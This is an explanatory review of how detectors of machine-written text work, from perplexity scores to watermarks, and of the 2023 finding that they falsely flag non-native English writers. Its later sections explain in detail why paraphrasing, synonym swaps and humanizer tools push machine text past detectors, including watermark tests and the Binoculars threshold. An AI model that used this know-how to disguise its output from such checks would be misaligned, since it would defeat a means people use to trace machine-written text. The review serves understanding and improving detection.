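# Rewording machine-written text to avoid detection, and the bias of detectors against non-native English writers

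## What do detectors of machine-written text measure?

A detector of machine-written text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the text as machine-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) lists academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring among the uses of detectors. Some detectors are research prototypes with public code, and others are commercial products such as GPTZero and Pangram.

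Research has found two weaknesses in detectors of machine-written text. Rewording a machine-written text can change the result even when the meaning stays roughly the same. Detectors can also flag human writing that resembles a model's, a problem that first drew wide attention when they flagged essays by non-native writers of English. Both weaknesses come from the quantities that detectors compute, most of which are based on the probabilities a language model assigns to words.

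### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. (Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but this section calls them words.) *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on running detectors with proprietary models, gives an example where the probabilities after "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with the remainder spread over other words. To write, the model picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. To score existing text, a detector runs a model over it and records the probability the model assigned to each word.

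Perplexity boils those probabilities down to one number. For a text of T words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) )

where p₁ is the model's probability for the first word, p₂ its probability for the second word given the first, and so on. Take four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their natural logs are −0.69, −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, the mean is −1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. So the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 2.8 equally likely words. Now swap the last word for a rarer one with probability 0.01. Perplexity jumps to 6.3, from one word in four.

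Machine text tends to have low perplexity. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, to score answers that people and chatbots gave to the same kinds of question. The median perplexity was 26.4 for the human answers and 6.4 for ChatGPT's. On a second set of questions, the medians were 25.1 for human answers and 10.0 for answers from the open model Mistral-7B. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. When the smallest version of GPT-2 was used instead of GPT-2 XL, the largest, the median for the first set of human answers was 44.3.

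The cause of this gap is less certain than its existence. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model reproduces the writing habits of people in aggregate, whereas an individual chooses words to suit a meaning and a situation, without particularly favoring statistically likely ones. Sampling widens the gap because most systems draw from the more probable words to keep the text coherent. Bao and colleagues also suspect that the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot skews it further toward probable words, which would explain why their detector did better on ChatGPT than on the older GPT-3.

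### Scores without training

A threshold on perplexity is enough to make a working detector. This detector is zero-shot, meaning that it uses a language model's word probabilities and needs no training on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Papers usually report it as mean log-likelihood, the average of the log p terms in the formula above. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, so either can be calculated from the other.

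Log-rank uses each word's place in the model's list of candidates instead of its probability. The top candidate has rank 1 and contributes log 1 = 0, the hundredth contributes 4.6, and the detector averages over the text. A low average suggests machine text. The two measures can differ, since a word with probability 0.3 may rank first in one sentence and second in another. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference by dividing the absolute value of the average log-probability by the average log-rank. The ratio tends to be larger for machine text.

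Ranks are also easy to show to a reader. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours a word green if it was among the model's top ten candidates, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple beyond that. In the paper's sample, human texts used words from outside the top hundred 2.41 times as often as machine texts. Thirty-five student volunteers told real text from generated text with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

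Raw predictability is a flawed measure because it also depends on the subject of a text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply is quite predictable given the request. But the detector has only the reply, and without the request the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" is improbable, so the reply passes as human. Several of the better zero-shot detectors instead measure predictability against a baseline.

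In *DetectGPT* (2023), Mitchell, Lee and colleagues take the baseline from the text itself. Their program blanks out random two-word spans until it has removed 15% of the words, fills the gaps with a second model, and repeats this to get, say, a hundred lightly altered copies. The score is the drop in log probability from the original to the copies:

score = log p(original) − average of log p(copy)

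The program then divides by the spread of the copies' log probabilities, which improves the result slightly. The reasoning behind the method is that a model's own output sits near a local peak of probability, because it already consists of words the model rates highly, so most small changes lower its probability. In a human text, a small change may raise the probability or lower it, so the average drop is near zero. An odd topic can still mislead DetectGPT, although it ought to matter less here because the copies are mostly about capybaras too. In the test by Hans and colleagues, the astrophysicist passage scored 0.14, below the threshold of 0.17, so DetectGPT classified it as human.

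A hundred copies means about a hundred runs of the scoring model for every text. Fast-DetectGPT gets by with one. It leaves the passage as it is and looks, at each position, at the other words the model could have put there. If μ is the average log probability of such alternative choices over the whole passage and σ is their standard deviation, then

score = (log p(passage) − μ) / σ

which is how far the actual words stand above the typical alternative. Bao and colleagues found scores around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text, and a speed-up of about 340 times over DetectGPT.

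Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, brings in a second model. Its score is a ratio:

score = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity of the text

The numerator is the log of ordinary perplexity. For the denominator, two closely related models (Falcon-7B and its chat-tuned sibling) each predict the next word at every position, and the program measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other's. This estimates how unpredictable any machine's text would be at those positions, whatever the topic. A low ratio means the words are more predictable than that baseline, and the detector flags text with a ratio below 0.901. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text, but a ratio of 0.73. The opening chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* had a fairly similar log-perplexity, 2.72, but a ratio of 0.99.

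In practice, the model that wrote a text is unknown, so the detector uses a stand-in to score it. This works to the extent that language models resemble one another. Hans and colleagues speculate that models are similar because they have nearly identical designs and are trained largely on data from the same web crawls. But the resemblance has limits. In a small check with models from March 2024, Binoculars missed 3% of texts from Google's Gemini and 58% from GPT-4.

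### Trained classifiers

The other large family of detectors is trained classifiers, which learn from labelled human and machine texts instead of using a formula. Developers typically start from a language-processing network such as RoBERTa, add an output layer with two classes, and adjust the whole network until it sorts the training examples correctly. The score is the probability it assigns to the class "machine". OpenAI released an early classifier along with GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) put its accuracy at about 95% on passages of 510 tokens and roughly 90% on shorter passages of about 70 words.

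Such a classifier isn't told what to look for, so it may use any difference between the human and machine texts it is trained on. Chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones, for example, and a classifier could do well by learning length alone. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Their five classifiers were almost perfect on text like their training data, but one of them did little or no better than guessing on a different kind of question with answers from models absent from that data.

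Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers, as far as their makers disclose how they work. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) describes GPTZero as a trained detector that uses perplexity and "burstiness", the variation from one sentence to the next, which tends to be greater in human writing. The line between trained classifiers and detectors based on such statistics is therefore blurry. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how Pangram's developers pair human texts with machine-written "mirrors" that closely match their content. They run a first version of the classifier over a large pool of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training set along with new mirrors, and train it again. Because the paired texts match in content, the classifier can't use topic to tell them apart and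 has to rely mainly on how they are written.

Two other methods need help from the company that runs the model. Watermarking adds a statistical pattern to the text as the model writes it, which a matching test can later detect. Retrieval detection compares a text with the company's stored record of everything its model has written. Su and colleagues point out that third parties cannot use either method, so a teacher or editor who suspects a text is machine-written generally has to rely on the detectors above.

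### From score to verdict

Every detector needs a threshold for flagging text. A looser threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of machine-written texts flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts flagged). Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of short stories by ChatGPT when its false positive rate on human stories was 1%, and 98% when that rate was 10%.

To compare detectors fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate and report the detection rate at that level. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) fix the false positive rate at 1% in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, though they say even this is probably too high for real use. Shill and Nandi also use 1%. They score a set of human documents, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of half of them, and measure everything on the other half.

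The other common figure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient for researchers because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead other readers because it includes thresholds that nobody would use in its average. Two invented detectors show how misleading it can be. Each scores 100 human and 100 machine texts, and a higher score means more machine-like.

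| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 90 score 10; the other ten score 81, 82, … 90 | one at each score from 1 to 100 |
| Machine texts | 95 score 50; five score 95 | 70 score 110; 30 score 60.5 |
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.88 |
| Threshold that flags one human text | 90 | 100 |
| Machine texts flagged there | 5 | 70 |

For detector A, 95 of the machine texts score higher than 90 of the 100 human texts, and the other five score higher than all 100, so AUROC is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.905. The remaining ten human texts, perhaps the most formulaic ones, score higher than those 95 machine texts. Despite the high AUROC, a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging nine of those ten human texts catches only five machine texts. Detector B has a lower AUROC but catches 70.

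Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates when few false positives are allowed. Shill and Nandi measured an AUROC of 0.874 for RADAR, a classifier trained against a rewording program, and 0.854 for Binoculars. But at 1% false positives, RADAR detected 24% of the machine texts and Binoculars detected 74%. Krishna and colleagues found that DetectGPT detected none of the texts from GPT-3.5 at 1% false positives, so they reported its detection rate at 20% instead. Hans and colleagues say that AUROC often doesn't correlate at all with detection rates when the false positive rate is below 1%. AUROC is still useful for checking whether a score distinguishes machine text from human text at all, but someone who has to act on a flag needs the detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

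Even that figure holds only for texts like those used to set the threshold. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors, as shipped, on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English wrote between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them as machine-written, while log-rank flagged 100.0%. At the very least, log-rank's threshold was wrong for these manuscripts.

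### Wording as the only evidence

Zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers both infer a text's origin from its wording alone. Their input is a string of characters, with no record of who typed it or when.

Hans and colleagues write that their score estimates how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced a text. They tested it on cases where this differs from who actually produced the text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, because it appears so often in training data that models can reproduce it almost word for word. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech was also classified as machine text. Strings of random tokens, which no person would write, scored about 1.35 and were confidently classified as human, further from the machine range than the average human text at around 1. These results all fit the detector's own definition, because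 a language model could easily produce the Constitution but would almost never produce the random strings.

Park and colleagues tested detectors on manuscripts before and after a professional editor corrected the English, so the author and content stayed the same and only the wording changed. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the manuscripts, while a trained classifier called MAGE flagged fewer.

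## What did Liang and colleagues find in 2023?

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and three colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on human essays and chatbot text, then had ChatGPT reword both and ran the detectors on the new versions. The paper first appeared in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, and the journal *Patterns* published it that summer. Weixin Liang, the first author, learned Cantonese and Mandarin before English and was skeptical of claims that detectors were almost perfectly accurate, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023).

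### Two sets of human essays

The non-native sample consisted of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a standardized English test for non-native speakers. The team collected them from a Chinese educational forum and used only essays from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For comparison, they took 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, from a public dataset for research on automated grading. The seven detectors, as they stood in March 2023, were Originality.AI, Quill.org's AI Writing Check, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a public detector from OpenAI.

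On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. Seven detectors each checked 91 TOEFL essays, giving 637 results. A later re-analysis of the study's public data, tidymodels' *Are GPT detectors fair?*, counts 390 flags among them, which matches the paper's average. For the American essays, 5.19% works out to 32 flags in 616 results. Liang and colleagues call this near-perfect accuracy. That is generous, since the flag rate is about five times the 1% limit that researchers now often set, but it is still about a twelfth of the rate for the TOEFL essays.

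Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 were flagged by all seven. A teacher who acted on any single flag would have wrongly accused nearly every student in the sample, and waiting until all seven detectors agreed would still have left about one in five wrongly accused.

The gap appeared in every detector tested. The statistical software project tidymodels calculated the difference between the false positive rates for non-native and native writers for each detector, using a larger set of native texts that includes college essays. Crossplag had the smallest difference, at 46 percentage points. GPTZero's was 51 and Originality.AI's was 71.

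### Rewording the human essays

Because exam candidates in China and schoolchildren in America differ in much more than their first language, Liang and colleagues also changed the wording of individual essays, which keeps the writer and the topic the same. They had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to resemble a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and the number of essays that all seven detectors flagged fell from 18 to one. They then had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays. Their rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%, nearly as high as for the original TOEFL essays.

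Before the first edit, every word of the TOEFL essays was the students' own, yet most of the detectors' verdicts were "machine". After the edit, a machine had chosen some of the words, and almost nine in ten verdicts were "human". A detector that worked as advertised would have flagged the edited essays at least as often as the originals. Liang and colleagues describe the consequence as a paradox: learners of English may need AI tools to avoid being accused of using AI. At a school that bans chatbots, an honest student could have to break the rule to avoid that accusation.

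The second edit is harder to interpret. Once ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays, they were partly machine-written, so a flag on one of them is not clearly a mistake. The detectors may have responded to some other habit of ChatGPT's rather than the simpler vocabulary. The TOEFL result counts against this explanation, because ChatGPT reworded those essays too and they drew far fewer flags. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, since plain prose may be closer to how ChatGPT writes by default. Having a person simplify the essays by hand would have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't do this. The closest comparison is later work by Park and colleagues, in which human editors did the rewording and the detectors' results changed in different directions.

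It is also unclear which model did the enriching. Liang and colleagues name GPT-4 in the first version of the paper. The revised version has "ChatGPT" in the results, GPT-4 in the discussion, and only ChatGPT-3.5 in the methods section. The discrepancy hardly matters for the main finding, but it would matter to anyone trying to repeat the experiment.

### Rewording machine text

The other half of the study concerns text that a chatbot wrote from the start. The team gave ChatGPT-3.5 the seven essay questions from the Common App, a shared application form for American colleges, and ran each one ten times. They removed the many answers in which ChatGPT wrote that it had no personal background to write about, which left 31 fake admission essays.

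Liang and colleagues report that detection of these essays fell from 100% to 13% after ChatGPT revised its own text once. The captions to their figures give these rates as "up to" 100% and "up to" 13%, so they are the rates of the most successful detector, whereas the rates for the human essays are averages. Thirteen percent of the 31 essays is four, so no detector caught more than four after the revision. With so few essays the percentage is imprecise (the true rate for that detector could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 29%), but a fall from 100% is far too large to be chance.

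For a second test, they had ChatGPT write a short scientific abstract for each of 145 student project titles from a Stanford course on language processing. Even before any revision, the detectors did worse on these than on the generated essays, with detection rates of up to 68%. After ChatGPT revised the abstracts once, the rates were no higher than 28%. Liang and colleagues attribute the low initial rates partly to perplexity, which was slightly higher for the generated abstracts than for the generated essays.

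The experiment shows that a detector's verdict is easy to change, but Liang and colleagues did not assess whether the revised texts were good or kept their original meaning. Keeping the meaning may not matter much in an admission essay about an invented life, but it does in a scientific abstract, where changing a term can make a sentence false.

The detectors were also mediocre overall. In the pooled data that tidymodels analysed, they flagged machine text in only 1,158 of 3,717 verdicts (31%). GPTZero had the highest AUROC, at 0.75, followed by Originality.AI at 0.68 and OpenAI's detector at 0.61. These figures probably include the revised texts, which would lower them, and the many TOEFL essays among the human texts also lower the AUROCs. Even so, a school using these products in March 2023 would have had a serious problem with missed machine text as well as with false accusations.

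### One cause for both results

Liang and colleagues attribute both the bias against non-native English writers and the success of rewording to detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If a detector flags predictable wording, it will flag people who write predictably and miss machine-written text that is less predictable. Both errors then come from using the same score to judge authorship.

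Their main evidence is that in all four rewording experiments, detectors flagged fewer texts when perplexity rose and more when it fell. Perplexity, measured with GPT-2 XL, rose when ChatGPT enriched the TOEFL essays and when it revised its own essays and abstracts. It fell when ChatGPT simplified the American essays.

The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73 (p ≈ 0.0001). All 91 came from the same forum and exam, so differences between Chinese exam candidates and American schoolchildren can't explain this result. The essay questions and the writers' skill probably still varied.

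Liang and colleagues cite earlier linguistic research in which non-native writers used a narrower vocabulary and simpler grammar than native ones. This supports the link between learners' writing and low perplexity but doesn't prove it, because learners also make mistakes that raise perplexity. A language model assigns low probability to a wrong preposition or an odd plural. The net effect could therefore differ between a beginner and an advanced learner. The paper gives no statistical test comparing the perplexity of the TOEFL essays with that of the American ones.

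Liang and colleagues compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, the last major machine learning conference whose submission deadline and author response period both came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than those from English-speaking countries (p = 0.035). To check whether weaker papers explained the difference, the team removed the part of the perplexity score that reviewers' ratings could predict and compared what was left. The difference remained (p = 0.033).

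This is fairly weak evidence. The test was one-sided, so it tested only for lower perplexity among non-native authors. A two-sided test would double the p-values to about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Liang and colleagues also describe it as a paired test, which needs matched items, but papers from two groups of countries have no natural partners, so either the description or the test is wrong. Country is also only a rough guide to an author's first language, since many researchers in the United States grew up speaking something other than English. That would make a real difference look smaller. Finally, nobody ran a detector on these abstracts, so the comparison shows differences in perplexity but not in how often detectors would falsely flag them.

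### Other explanations for the gap

Park and colleagues object to this general design because comparing groups of writers mixes language background with topic, field, purpose and personal habits. The TOEFL essays are exam answers, and exams may encourage stock phrases and a standard structure. Native speakers who had prepared for the same test might write in much the same way. Liang and colleagues didn't include native speakers' answers to the same TOEFL questions, which would have been the obvious control.

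In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues compared the TOEFL essays with 70 American college admission essays, most of them from a web page of successful examples. These were a poor match because applicants polish such essays for weeks. A later version used essays by eighth-graders, who are a better match because they presumably have a limited vocabulary too, and the detectors rarely flagged those essays either. So the gap doesn't depend on comparing learners with unusually accomplished writers, though it could still depend on something about the exam.

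Neither the "native" nor the "non-native" label is very reliable. Liang and colleagues say only that native speakers "presumably" wrote the college essays, and American eighth-grade classes include children who are still learning English. The tidymodels team asks readers to look up where each set of essays came from and to consider what "native writer" means in that light. The "non-native" writers all took the same exam, and their essays all came from one Chinese website. The result may or may not apply to native speakers of Spanish or Arabic, or to learners with much better English.

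The difference between 61% and 5% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 179 essays. The smaller figures are less precise. For example, 18 of 91 essays were flagged by all seven detectors, but the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Liang and colleagues call the work a pilot study and ask for larger and more varied datasets.

The experiments are much stronger evidence that detectors flagged essays because of their wording than because of the writer's first language. The rewording experiments compared the same essays before and after a change, so most of the objections to the group comparison don't apply to them. A native speaker with a plain style may well have been at similar risk of being flagged.

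The choice of detectors also limits the findings. Liang and colleagues say that most of the detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model, and that newer models might give different results. They left out DetectGPT because it needed far more computing power and few people used it at scale. The study predates Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. It also used each product's own verdicts, so it shows the gap at only one threshold per detector.

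Turnitin, which many universities use, was not among the seven detectors tested. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told The Markup that the training data included work by multilingual students and that the tool should not have this bias. But she conceded that it learns to treat more complex writing as more likely to be human, which is the pattern that worried Liang. Taylor Hahn, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, had noticed Turnitin flagging international students more often than others. In one case it labelled over 90% of a paper as machine-written, and the student promptly produced drafts and highlighted sources. Hahn's evidence was anecdotal, and Turnitin had not yet published research to support its assurance.

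The 61.22% figure comes from seven products in one month of 2023, so it can't serve as the error rate of detectors in general. The market has changed a good deal since then. Quill.org and its partner CommonLit had withdrawn AI Writing Check by August 2023, and GPTZero now says that its version 5.0 flags none of the same 91 TOEFL essays.

### The journal version and the recommendations

The *Patterns* version differs from the preprint mostly in emphasis. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* gives the journal version's average false positive rate as 61.3%, against 61.22% in the preprint. The public data give 390 out of 637, which rounds to 61.2%, so the journal figure may come from rounding at an earlier step. The essay samples are the same size. In the journal abstract, Liang and colleagues mention only the bias, while the preprint's abstract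 also covers how easy it is to get past detectors. This may be one reason people remember the study mainly for the TOEFL result. Liang's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, includes both the bias results and the evasion experiments.

In passages that Gizmodo quotes from the published paper, Liang and colleagues also warn that false flags could lead to harassment of non-native writers on social media, and that search engines that demote machine-written pages could make these writers harder to find. The study tested neither possibility. The risk to students is more concrete. The Markup reports that universities routinely warn international students that a misconduct charge can lead to suspension or expulsion and so endanger their visas.

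Liang and colleagues "strongly caution" against using detectors in evaluative or educational settings, particularly on work by non-native speakers. Their results justify this for the detectors they tested, which all wrongly flagged the work of the same 18 of 91 students. They also advise developers to look beyond plain perplexity, and suggest methods like DetectGPT and watermarking. This advice is more of a hope than a finding, because they didn't test either method for bias or resistance to rewording.

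In *Looking for ChatGPT again* (2023), Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, called false positives for non-native speakers the urgent problem, but thought later detectors might well reduce this particular bias. Evasion by editing seemed to him more likely to last, because people can revise a text against any detector they have access to. Keeping the detector secret would prevent that, but students would then face accusations based on the output of a program they were not allowed to examine.

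## Why does rewording change a detector's score?

Perplexity explains much of what Liang and colleagues found, but many detectors compute something else, and rewording affects each kind differently. Rewording can even make a detector more likely to flag the text, because the program that rewords it is usually a language model too.

### Perplexity and rank

The four-word example had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a perplexity of about 2.8. Replacing one of the 0.5 words with a synonym whose probability is 0.05 lowers the mean log probability from −1.04 to −1.62 and raises perplexity to about 5.0, although the sentence means much the same. Log-rank also rises. If the old word was the model's first choice and the synonym its tenth, that position now contributes log 10 = 2.3 instead of 0.

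A single swap changes perplexity less in a longer text. Making one word ten times less likely multiplies the perplexity of a T-word text by 10^(1/T), which is 1.78 for four words but only 1.01 for 200. But if a fifth of those 200 words become ten times less likely, perplexity rises by 58%. A swap can also change the probability of the words after it, because the model predicts each word from the ones before it. For example, changing "strong coffee" to "potent coffee" makes "coffee" harder to predict as well.

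In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues reworded machine-written passages of about 300 tokens with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues built. Mean perplexity rose from 5.2 to 7.7 after one pass, as much as if about one word in six had become ten times less likely. Four more passes raised it only to 8.7. DIPPER is also a language model, so it presumably tends to replace words with probable ones.

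Rewording shifts the scores of machine texts more than those of human texts, so a detector can't fully compensate by moving its threshold. Say a model's candidates for the next word include "important" at 0.5, "useful" at 0.2 and "weighty" at 0.01. Probabilities at one position add up to 1, so if a machine text has "important", no replacement can be more likely, and nearly all are much less likely. If a person wrote "weighty", a replacement could be more or less likely, and a rewriter may well choose "important", which makes the text more predictable. Over a whole passage, these changes in predictability partly cancel out in a human text but mostly add up in a machine text.

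The cancelling is only partial because synonyms tend to be rarer than the words they replace. When Shill and Nandi swapped synonyms into both human and machine texts, both moved toward the human end of the scale, and the machine texts moved further. Swapping synonyms therefore shifts both groups' scores and narrows the gap between them.

### Baselines and curvature

Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity by a baseline that corrects for an unusual topic but not for an unusual word. The baseline is calculated from two models' predictions at each position, regardless of which word actually appears there. A rarer synonym therefore raises the log-perplexity without changing the baseline at that position. For example, a hypothetical text with a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a baseline of 2.4 has a ratio of 0.83, which is below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars flags it. If rewording adds 0.2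 to the log-perplexity, the ratio rises to 0.92 and Binoculars no longer flags the text. In a real text, the baseline would probably change somewhat too, because an unusual word alters the predictions for the words after it.

DetectGPT compares the probability of a text with that of slightly altered copies. A reworded machine text is, in effect, already one of those copies, and it has moved off its local peak of probability. Altering it again may raise or lower its probability, so the average drop shrinks toward zero.

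Mitchell and colleagues give this a geometric form. Let f(x) be the log probability of text x, and let z be a small random change. Then

f(x) − average of f(x + z) ≈ −½ tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and tr(H), its trace, adds up the curvature in every direction. On a summit all the curvatures are negative, every step leads downhill and the score is positive. On an even slope, the steps uphill cancel the steps downhill and the score is near zero, however high or low the slope is. So DetectGPT loses a reworded text because the text has left its summit, and the loss of probability as such matters less. The formula treats texts as points in a continuous space of meanings, which is an idealisation, since nobody can change half a word's meaning by a tiny amount.

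Partial rewording leaves some of the signal that detectors use. Mitchell and colleagues imitated human revision by having a second model replace five-word stretches of machine-written news articles, and DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. Almost every detector they tried performed gradually worse as more text was replaced.

In Fast-DetectGPT, a detector by Bao and colleagues, a rare word can lower the score much more than a likely word raises it. Suppose only four words are possible at some position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. Their expected log probability is −1.16. The most likely word, at −0.69, is 0.47 above that average, while the rarest, at −3.00, is 1.83 below it. One rare synonym can therefore cancel the contribution of about four top choices elsewhere in the passage.

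### Trained classifiers

Similar arithmetic can't explain how rewording affects a trained classifier. Training draws a boundary between the human and machine examples in the training set. Where the set has no examples, the boundary's position is more or less accidental. Rewording can push a machine text into such a region, where the classifier may label it human.

Machine-written text can differ from a detector's training data even if nobody has disguised it. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-2 were about as good as DetectGPT on English news, clearly worse on English scientific writing, and useless on German. The German texts were ordinary machine output, but they didn't resemble the training data.

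In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) offer more direct evidence about rewriting. All three work at Pangram, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They studied humanizers, tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. They trained one classifier without humanized text and another on a dataset that was about 0.7% humanized text, which the training procedure repeated to give it more weight. The second classifier was more robust, even against humanizers that were absent from its training set. The extra examples could help only if rewriting had left some signs of machine text, so the first classifier's misses came at least partly from gaps in its training data.

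Shill and Nandi found that swapping synonyms alone barely changes the scores of some trained classifiers. They reason that such classifiers respond to word choice and style rather than to probabilities, and that synonyms leave word choice and style intact. That can't be the full explanation, because swapping in a synonym changes word choice, but the evidence a classifier uses may be spread so widely through the text that changing a few words has little effect.

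In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) searched 50 machine texts for single-word substitutions that would lower a RoBERTa classifier's score. In 49 of them, no substitution lowered it enough to be worth making. Creanga and Dinu take this to mean that the signal is spread throughout the text. Another possible explanation is that the scores were too close to the maximum to show a change in the underlying evidence, since the classifier gave machine texts an average of 0.9999 out of 1.

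Some classifiers use a text's structure instead of its wording, and rewording should leave structure alone. *SlopShape* (2026) describes one for commercial blog posts that uses 176 structural features. When reworded versions replaced the machine-written posts, its macro-F1, an accuracy measure on which a perfect classifier scores 100, fell only from 97.0 to 96.1. But a comparison classifier that used only features of wording lost little more, falling from 88.1 to 87.1. The reworded posts must have kept most of their machine-like style, so the test was too mild to show that structure holds up better than wording.

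### Watermarks

A watermark test doesn't rely on any assumption about how people write, but rewording defeats it by removing the words that carry the pattern. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used design. Before each new word, a program converts the previous word into a number and uses it to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a fixed bonus to the model's scores for the green words. The bonus makes a green word more likely when several words would fit, but it has almost no effect when only one would, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so the text still reads normally.

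Anyone who has the program can rebuild the lists and count the green words, without access to the model. The test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green words, T is the length of the text and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A text without the watermark should have about gT green words, and the square root is the standard deviation of that count. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds chance.

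With T = 200 and g = 0.5, a text without the watermark has 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 150 green words has z = 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which here requires at least 129 green words. A text without the watermark passes that threshold about 3 times in 100,000. When they watermarked 200-token passages from OPT, an open language model, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens.

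Suppose another model rewords the text. It doesn't have the lists, so its words are green only half the time. The list for each word depends on the word before it, so replacing one word may also make the next word count as red, even if that word was green and hasn't changed. If the rewording re-draws 70% of the positions, counting both replaced words and the words affected by them, the expected number of green words is 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 100 = 115. That gives z = 2.1, well under the threshold. Krishna and colleagues point out that if the watermarked model did the rewording, the new text would carry the watermark too.

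Light editing lowers a watermark detector's score much less than paraphrasing does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green and an editor who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. At worst, this makes 400 tokens red, the 200 new ones and the 200 that follow them, and the z-score is still 6.3. A paraphraser that rewrites whole sentences can change far more of the text.

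The text with 115 green words still has a trace of the watermark, since 57.5% of its words are green instead of 50%. That trace is too weak to detect in 200 words. At the same share, an 800-word text would have 460 green words and z = 4.2, which is enough to flag it.

This test also avoids the problem that Liang and colleagues found. The lists are random, so about half the words should be green even when someone writes plain, predictable English. Repetition can still inflate the count, however. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

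Retrieval detection searches a provider's stored outputs and can compare meanings rather than exact words, so rewording that keeps the meaning affects it much less.

### Traces of the rewriter

A program that rewrites a text replaces one model's habits with another's. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) call these habits fingerprints, which are slight differences in how often a model uses particular words, letter sequences and parts of speech. They trained a simple classifier on these frequencies to tell whether a person, ChatGPT or Google's Flan-T5 had written each text in a collection. Its average F1 was 0.94 (F1 combines the share of a group's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right, and 1 is perfect). The fingerprints stayed recognisable across subjects, but the classifier missed many more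 texts from models it had not trained on.

Language models can have different fingerprints even when they are trained on exactly the same data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell the outputs of such models apart when the models differed in size, training settings or even random seed. A rewriting model therefore seems likely to leave recognisable patterns in its text.

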